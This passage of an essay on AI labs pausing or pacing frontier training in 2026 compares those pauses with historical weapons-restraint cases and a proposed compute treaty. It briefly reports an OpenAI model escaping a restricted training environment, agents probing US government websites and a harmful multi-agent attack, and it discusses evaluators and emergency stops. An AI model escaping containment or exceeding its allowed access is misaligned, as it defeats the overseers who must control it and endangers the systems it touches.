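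The second pause began on 20 September, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. It announced the pause several days later, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026) and said it expected to pause again in future.

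Training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI said in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

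Outsiders could do little to check OpenAI's reasons. Liu reports suspicions that the August pause was marketing, and that other companies might use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position loses less by pausing training if it can use the idle chips to serve customers. But both pauses followed serious incidents, and the second led to specific new safeguards, so safety was probably a real reason, even if not the only one.

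### Amodei's three steps

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

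He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. Current models give researchers much more to study. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

The plan has three steps:

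1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation, much the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

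Anthropic committed only to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did. The second depends on other companies and on governments. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support. This fits Anthropic's position in June, when, according to Fudan University, it argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a collective one.

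Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they do not slow anything down themselves. Liu's sceptics could not check this at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access as embedded evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

In its first findings from this access, METR estimated from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This is a problem because rivals need to know one another's pace if restraint is to last, and the details that would convince them may also help them speed up.

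### Support from other companies and the White House Accord

Other company heads supported a slowdown, usually on condition that everyone took part. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. The Next Web reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body to review models before release, while Amodei had suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could halt dangerous releases.

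The companies made their one joint commitment on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

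The Accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). If the companies keep their word, the Accord could make a race less careless, but it gives none of them a reason to expect the others to slow down.

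### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

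Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It has also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

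Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, but it is a counterexample to Martin's observation that investors punish talk of slowing down.

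The table separates what each company did alone from what depended on others.

| When in 2026 | Who | What they did | What it required of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest run on hold | Nothing |
| September | Anthropic | Promised access for embedded evaluators | Nothing |
| September | Anthropic | Proposed limits on the rate of AI progress | Agreement, with government support |
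| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Nothing |
| 29 September | Six companies | Promised monitoring, audits and board oversight | The same promise, with no penalty for breaking it |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining, adopted a 14-day wait and paused launches | Nothing |

### Whether any rival slowed down

There is no public sign that any rival slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic had done so. OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own incidents. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would follow Anthropic, and by 5 December none had announced a matching delay.

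Anthropic's own delay is the closest thing to a response to OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei did not present it as one. He had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but that was a reaction to OpenAI's accident, not to its restraint. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its models unusually fast in the autumn, so OpenAI's pauses do not seem to have slowed it at the time.

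Five days is too short to judge the response to Anthropic's delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a follower willing to pace keeps going at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The companies might also be waiting for better evidence that the delay is real.

Safety practices have spread more readily than restraint. In mid-November, about a month after Anthropic gave METR access, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI may have been matching its competitor, as Amodei would expect. But it had also just signed an Accord that called for outside evaluators, and had its own incidents to answer for, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than letting a rival get ahead.

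### Why six weeks became two or three days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. The pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, according to the group's model. The estimated delays are longer for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model for AI research. The table shows the median delay to two milestones.

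| Length of the wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

When a company postpones a training run by six weeks, its researchers can keep testing ideas, and a run that starts in January can use what they learn in November and December. The company mainly loses six weeks of using the new model in its research.

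Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does. If the company works without it for 42 days, it loses 42 × 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or about 2.4 days of research at the new speed. This simple illustration gives an answer similar to the AI Futures Project's, which came from a different method.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another, and the effect grows as AI does more of the research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay research by about seven days, and the wait for the next model would add to that delay. In the AI Futures estimates, waiting delays the first milestone by roughly the length of one wait and the second by nearly twice that.

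These calculations also explain how Amodei can call six weeks substantial while Lifland calls the effect small. Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late and lose customers or its place at the front, but its research may be delayed by only a few days. A slowdown can therefore hurt a company's business without delaying the danger by much.

If a rival is just behind, even those few days of delay may disappear, because the rival will reach the dangerous capability at nearly the same time. OpenAI's September pause was so short that it could hardly have delayed progress by more than about eleven days, and other companies kept training their models throughout it.

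### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The result depends heavily on how much a new model speeds up research, which nobody knows in advance. If the gain in the example were 50% instead of 6%, the six-week delay would set research back 14 days, which is several times the AI Futures estimate but only a third of the delay itself.

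The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. The 14-day figures are also based on the assumption that Anthropic keeps up the wait throughout the period in which AI increasingly improves itself, but the company has promised only an experiment.

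The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger policy, so an estimate that small measures achieve little supports its case. But the simple calculation suggests the same thing without relying on the group's model.

None of these estimates measures how much safer the delayed model will be. If the 100 or so employees who changed jobs find a serious fault in Anthropic's training methods, six weeks of their work could improve safety far more than a three-day postponement. Their move may also slow capability research, which would make the true delay longer. It will be hard to judge whether the extra work makes a difference until Anthropic or its evaluators report what it produced.

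### Waiting periods, research caps and safety thresholds

The second essay also proposes legislation. Amodei wants it to require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. It would set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. It would also pace frontier development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

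Lifland supports the first three proposals and likes the waiting period, though he would make it longer. To pace the frontier, he prefers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Under the square-root rule, a cap that halved research computing would slow research to about 71% of its previous speed, a loss of about three and a half months of progress every year. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers.

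A cap has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them, but he still wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. A safety threshold is harder for regulators to apply, but it is tied more directly to the danger. It would let a company that had solved its safety problems continue, while a cap would slow all companies regardless of how careful they were.

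Both a cap and a waiting period would need close supervision. Inspectors would have to tell research apart from serving customers, when the same chips can do both, and check that nobody was secretly using a new model to improve its successor. This is another reason embedded evaluators come first in Amodei's plan.

A company could adopt either measure alone, but a law would also apply to its domestic rivals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first. Domestic rules would make restraint mutual among American companies, but the country's restraint would still be one-sided.

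### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading companies' standing safety policies already address the possibility that a rival is less careful. Brundage found escape clauses for this case in three policies, and their triggers differ.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its requirements in response to one careless release, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

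Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. It presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Google DeepMind could therefore decline to adopt the measures because too few other developers had adopted similar ones, even if no rival had made a reckless release.

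Anthropic has changed its clause the most. In 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk, and it promised to be open about the danger and to press the US government to regulate.

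Under the third version of the policy, from 2026, if Anthropic is ahead, it will delay development and deployment "as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But it need not keep delaying once it no longer has a lead.

The reasoning of 2025 resembles RAND's assumption that the full harm occurs as soon as one side is reckless. Both fit misuse better than loss of control, where a second reckless company can add almost as much danger as the first.

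The 2026 version is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, in which the leader lets its follower catch up and both then pace together. Anthropic's clause cannot bind the follower, so it does not guarantee that second stage. Since leads between American companies often last only weeks or a few months, the promise may not gain much time unless a rival makes a similar one.

Policies of this kind can also lead a company to slow down. Signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level triggered stricter internal requirements in August and contributed to the pause. A written threshold gave the company a reason to act before anyone could prove the model was dangerous.

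### The arguments over pacing

Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", by which he means using competition for staff and customers to spread careful practices. He says the phrase does not mean that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed that.

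Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages other developers to be more careful, but its progress also encourages them to move faster. Amodei himself says that a company can to some extent spread good practices without being in the lead. Mowshowitz concludes that the bargain is a poor one if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, as he believes they are. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both men, since OpenAI now has embedded assessors too, but no rival has matched Anthropic's delay.

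Other critics suspect that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the objections to the July letter. The concern is reasonable, because mandatory tests and resident evaluators would burden a new competitor more than a company with billions in revenue. It applies less well to Anthropic's training delay, which places no burden on anyone else. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with federal rules, both of which an industry seeking protection might be expected to oppose.

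The same list includes the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. This objection was stronger in July than in December, by which time the companies had shown that they could halt some of their own work, though only briefly and without stopping their rivals.

The Trump administration opposes any slowing down of the country. In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was well ahead of China. His administration had also argued that international rules for AI would hold the country back. These objections are stronger against a national moratorium, which could use up the American lead over China, than against one company's short pause, since the other American companies can keep the country ahead.

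Lifland agrees that the lead is too short for a long national slowdown, but he would still pause AI research as soon as possible, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and he would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

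Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, but his proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year by the AI Futures estimates. Lifland wants many years. Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months, so both plans need either Chinese cooperation or another advantage, such as Parrack's nine-to-one ratio in computing power, that lets the United States slow down for longer than its lead.

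## One-sided restraint in earlier weapons programmes

No AI company visibly slowed down in 2026 because OpenAI or Anthropic had done so, but those slowdowns were brief and very recent. Historians know far more about twentieth-century weapons programmes, and can read both sides' records for some of them. The useful questions in each case are what one side gave up, what its rival knew, what the rival did next, and whether the restraint was the reason. The last is the hardest to answer, because the rival might have continued or stopped whatever the other side did.

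### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to record who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

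Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's attempt to delay publication from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!", but in March he reluctantly agreed to delay his group's results. Prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. The scheme still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, the only one besides Columbia's that was doing the crucial experiment.

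Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected Germany and the Soviet Union to obtain the manuscripts anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the important neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter sent to an American journal before all the Americans had joined. In both versions, Joliot mistook an accident for evidence that the Americans were not holding back.

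Columbia then published too. On 22 April Joliot's team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Joliot's team was the only one that wanted to publish, but its decision ended the others' restraint, as in the unilateralist's curse.

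A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this quiet, but a senior physicist at Columbia persuaded him to withhold the result. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. The restraint could work without any response from Germany because German scientists lacked the Americans' result. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

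Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) had already proposed military uses of atomic energy, based on research mostly published abroad. Then the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

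According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the letter alone would probably not have been enough. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible. Stalin began a small programme, and its scientific head, Kurchatov, later pleaded for more support. The journals' silence revealed the American project, but information from spies probably mattered more.

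### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and can be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials secretly debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously hoped to avoid developing the hydrogen bomb.

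According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents of the bomb trusted in the American margin of safety and argued that the United States could not persuade others to forgo the bomb unless it did so first. Supporters thought that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that if the United States held back, it would be in second place at best.

President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, describes the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

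The United States therefore gave nothing up, but Soviet records show that a halt would have had to stop a programme already under way. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the Soviet government ordered official work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union would not wait, but the Soviet order was a response to American work. Three months earlier, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had handed over documents on American studies, which Soviet leaders took as evidence of major advances.

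American progress kept driving the Soviet programme. Within four days of Truman's order, a Soviet committee was discussing how to ensure progress on the bomb, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. After an American test in November 1952, the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, told the scientists to make every effort. Another American test in March 1954 convinced the scientists that an efficient design existed, and they found its principle within weeks. They tested their own version in November 1955.

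An American halt might therefore have slowed the Soviet scientists even if Stalin showed no restraint. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces two alternative histories by York, who had run an American weapons laboratory. In both, the United States begins a crash programme only after the Soviet Union tests a 400-kiloton bomb, which used some fusion, in August 1953.

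In the scenario York thought more likely, Soviet scientists don't have the American test of 1952 to spur them on, and the United States still builds a full hydrogen bomb first, in 1955 or 1956. In the worst case, Soviet scientists work as fast as they really did, and the two countries finish at about the same time. Until then the Americans would have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, and in 1955 they had 3,057 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 200. Wellerstein points out that nobody knows how far the American breakthrough of 1951 depended on the crash programme. Even so, York makes a good case that the United States could safely have held back even if the Soviet Union cheated.

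There is much less reason to think that Stalin would have held back too. Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or as stupidity, and would have exploited it (reproduced in EncycloSearch). Sakharov also dismissed the idea of an agreement not to build the bomb, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). Holloway, who worked from Soviet documents and interviews, has similar doubts because of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" (quoted in Amok Dispatch). But Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a practical hydrogen bomb. A delay of a few years would have left the decision to his successors, who in fact continued the programme without a break.

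Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that his advisers had left out a third. Fermi and another committee member, Isidor Rabi, had proposed inviting every country to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure of having a working bomb without testing it, and the United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. So each side could have held back as long as it saw no test, while continuing theoretical work in case the pledge failed. This is close to the conditional restraint in the models of repeated choice. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain the idea further.

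### The test moratorium, 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would unilaterally stop nuclear tests. The United States and Britain kept testing, and after six months he ordered Soviet tests to resume. In November, with talks on a treaty under way, all three countries stopped. CEPA's *Sakharov a Russian hero for our time* calls this a tacit moratorium. It lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a new series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever.

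Khrushchev's first halt to nuclear testing did not stop his rivals from testing at the time. It may have put pressure on them to negotiate, but the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, so it gave up little by halting and the Americans could discount the move. Radioactive fallout was also harming people everywhere, which gave governments a reason to stop testing whatever their rivals did. Sakharov calculated that even a supposedly clean one-megaton bomb would eventually kill 6,600 people.

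The later, mutual halt lasted nearly three years without inspections, largely because everyone could detect a big test in the atmosphere. Preparations were much easier to hide, and the Soviet Union had a full series of tests ready when it broke the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden AI development gives a cheat the same kind of head start. Restraint resumed in 1963, when the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

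### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks and closed its weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

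Soviet leaders knew what Nixon had announced, but they didn't believe it. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, writes that they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat. The convention still allowed defensive research, which can look much like weapons research from outside. Belfield presents this mistake as only part of the explanation for the Soviet programme, which also had powerful military and industrial supporters who influenced leaders' views of whether it was needed.

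Nixon's decision therefore failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it probably didn't cause the expansion. Soviet leaders were responding to an American programme they imagined, and a real one would have given them at least as much reason to expand. The United States lost little military strength, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and it gained a treaty that most countries have since joined. The decision didn't prevent accidents in the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby.

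### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He also took American strategic bombers off alert. He did not make these steps conditional on a treaty, but he asked the Soviet Union to take similar ones. Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later, closely matching several of the measures and adding a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

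The timing and the close match leave little doubt that Bush's announcement prompted Gorbachev's, though circumstances also favoured a matching response. Short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved that July. A failed coup in Moscow in August had made both governments worry about who might gain control of weapons scattered across the Soviet republics, so each had its own reasons to want them collected. The two countries had also just signed a treaty to reduce their long-range weapons. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had completed its share.

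### Racing against a rival that had stopped

A government can also make the opposite mistake and race against a rival that is not racing. Many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, but Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons: the bomb would come too late for the war, other weapons needed the materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Belfield thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Soviet spies took so much information from it that the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war.

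Readers of the essay objected that this is hindsight, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and nobody could rule it out in 1939. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Their decision to continue after the reason had gone is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter. He was the only scientist who did, and officials kept him from explaining why by threatening to deport him.

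The American missile build-up of the late 1950s followed a similar course. It was a response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. Officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret, and the build-up continued. A few years earlier, the United States had built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the bombers it was expected to build, and they could not reach the American mainland.

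Belfield admits that such cases do not establish a general tendency to overestimate rivals, and rivals have also been underestimated. In 1945, American scientists predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. It took four years and six weeks, yet York recalls that nearly all officials were surprised. The Americans were also right to fear that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb programme.

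If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, an American crash programme to beat it there would repeat the error of the 1940s. Belfield suggests watching government spending, the use of compute, and whether leading researchers stop publishing. Flerov used the last sign successfully in 1942, but it is weaker now because AI companies keep quiet about their methods for commercial reasons.

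### When restraint was answered

The table compares the five cases of actual or proposed restraint. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Could a rival check? | Value of what was given up | Trust in motives | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Hardly | High for the scientists | Mixed | Joliot published |
| Hydrogen bomb halt, proposed 1949 | Yes, once someone tested | High | Very low | Nobody tried it |
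| Test moratorium, 1958 | Tests yes, preparations no | Moderate | Low | Held for nearly three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly | Low for the United States | Very low | Secret Soviet expansion |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Partly | Low | Fairly high | Gorbachev matched them |

These cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because historians remember them for being unusual. It is also hard to separate the conditions behind each outcome. In 1991 the weapons had little value and trust was higher than it had been for decades, so either might explain the result. The comparison still helps in judging which features of AI make rivals more or less likely to reciprocate restraint.

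The nuclear test moratorium held among governments that distrusted one another, which suggests that being able to detect a breach can partly make up for a lack of trust. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was public and genuine, but the United States could not easily prove that it had no secret programme. AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear tests. Outsiders may be able to find the data centre needed for a very large training run, but a better training method or an unreleased model leaves much less to see. An AI company that wants its restraint to influence rivals therefore has to give outsiders access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do.

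**The harm from being cheated.** The United States could probably have survived a broken hydrogen bomb pledge because it had thousands of atomic bombs. Joliot had no similar protection, and if a rival published first he could lose the credit and his funding. AI companies are mostly in Joliot's position, since leads among the American companies last weeks or months. The United States as a whole may be closer to its position in 1949, if its advantage in compute over China is as large as Parrack thinks. What the cheat stands to lose also matters. The Soviet Union suffered little for breaking the Biological Weapons Convention while it kept its programme secret.

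Bush and Nixon gave up weapons that their armed forces could do without. Frontier AI has both military and commercial value, so it is unlikely to be given up in the same way. Narrower limits are more likely to succeed. For instance, a company and most of its rivals lose little by refusing to release models that help people make biological weapons.

**Trust in the other side's motives.** Gorbachev could read Bush's announcement as an offer because their governments had spent years negotiating. Sakharov expected Stalin's government to read a similar offer as a trick. China has dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", which suggests that it would at first see an American pause as a trick too. Bush also named the steps he wanted in return, which made it easy for Gorbachev to show that he had understood. Neither OpenAI, in its pauses, nor Anthropic, in its delay, asked a rival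 to take a particular step.

Restraint may also slow a rival that does not intend to reciprocate. German physicists made errors without the American carbon measurement, and Soviet physicists worked harder after each American test. Restraint by a leading AI company may likewise slow companies that learn from its models. This works only if the follower cannot find the answer by itself, and Soviet scientists needed only weeks to find an answer once they knew that one existed.

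## Slowing the rival: agreements, export controls and threats of sabotage

A government that shows restraint can also try to slow its rival directly, rather than wait to see whether the rival will do the same. Companies can lobby for a treaty or export controls, but they can't impose either on a foreign competitor.

### A treaty to limit training

An agreement has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, so proposals usually limit the amount of computation used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a treaty with such a limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence with today's methods. The United States and China would lead the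 treaty and press other countries to join. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades.

The limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

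Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban new training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would let people keep using existing models. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total at 2025 prices) outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper threshold but only about a week to reach the lower one. A small group could therefore secretly carry out some of the runs that would need approval.

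A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as a run at the upper threshold does today. Some discoveries reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

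Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a new training method can be written down in a notebook. They are counting on the fact that few people can do such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview these researchers, and coworkers could report those who broke the rules.

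The treaty would let countries keep their data centres, so a country that broke it could quickly begin a dangerous training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. The treaty also mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well. Since that warning in November 2025, AI systems have taken on a growing share of research, so a treaty signed now might need those more intrusive controls from the start.

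### Plan A

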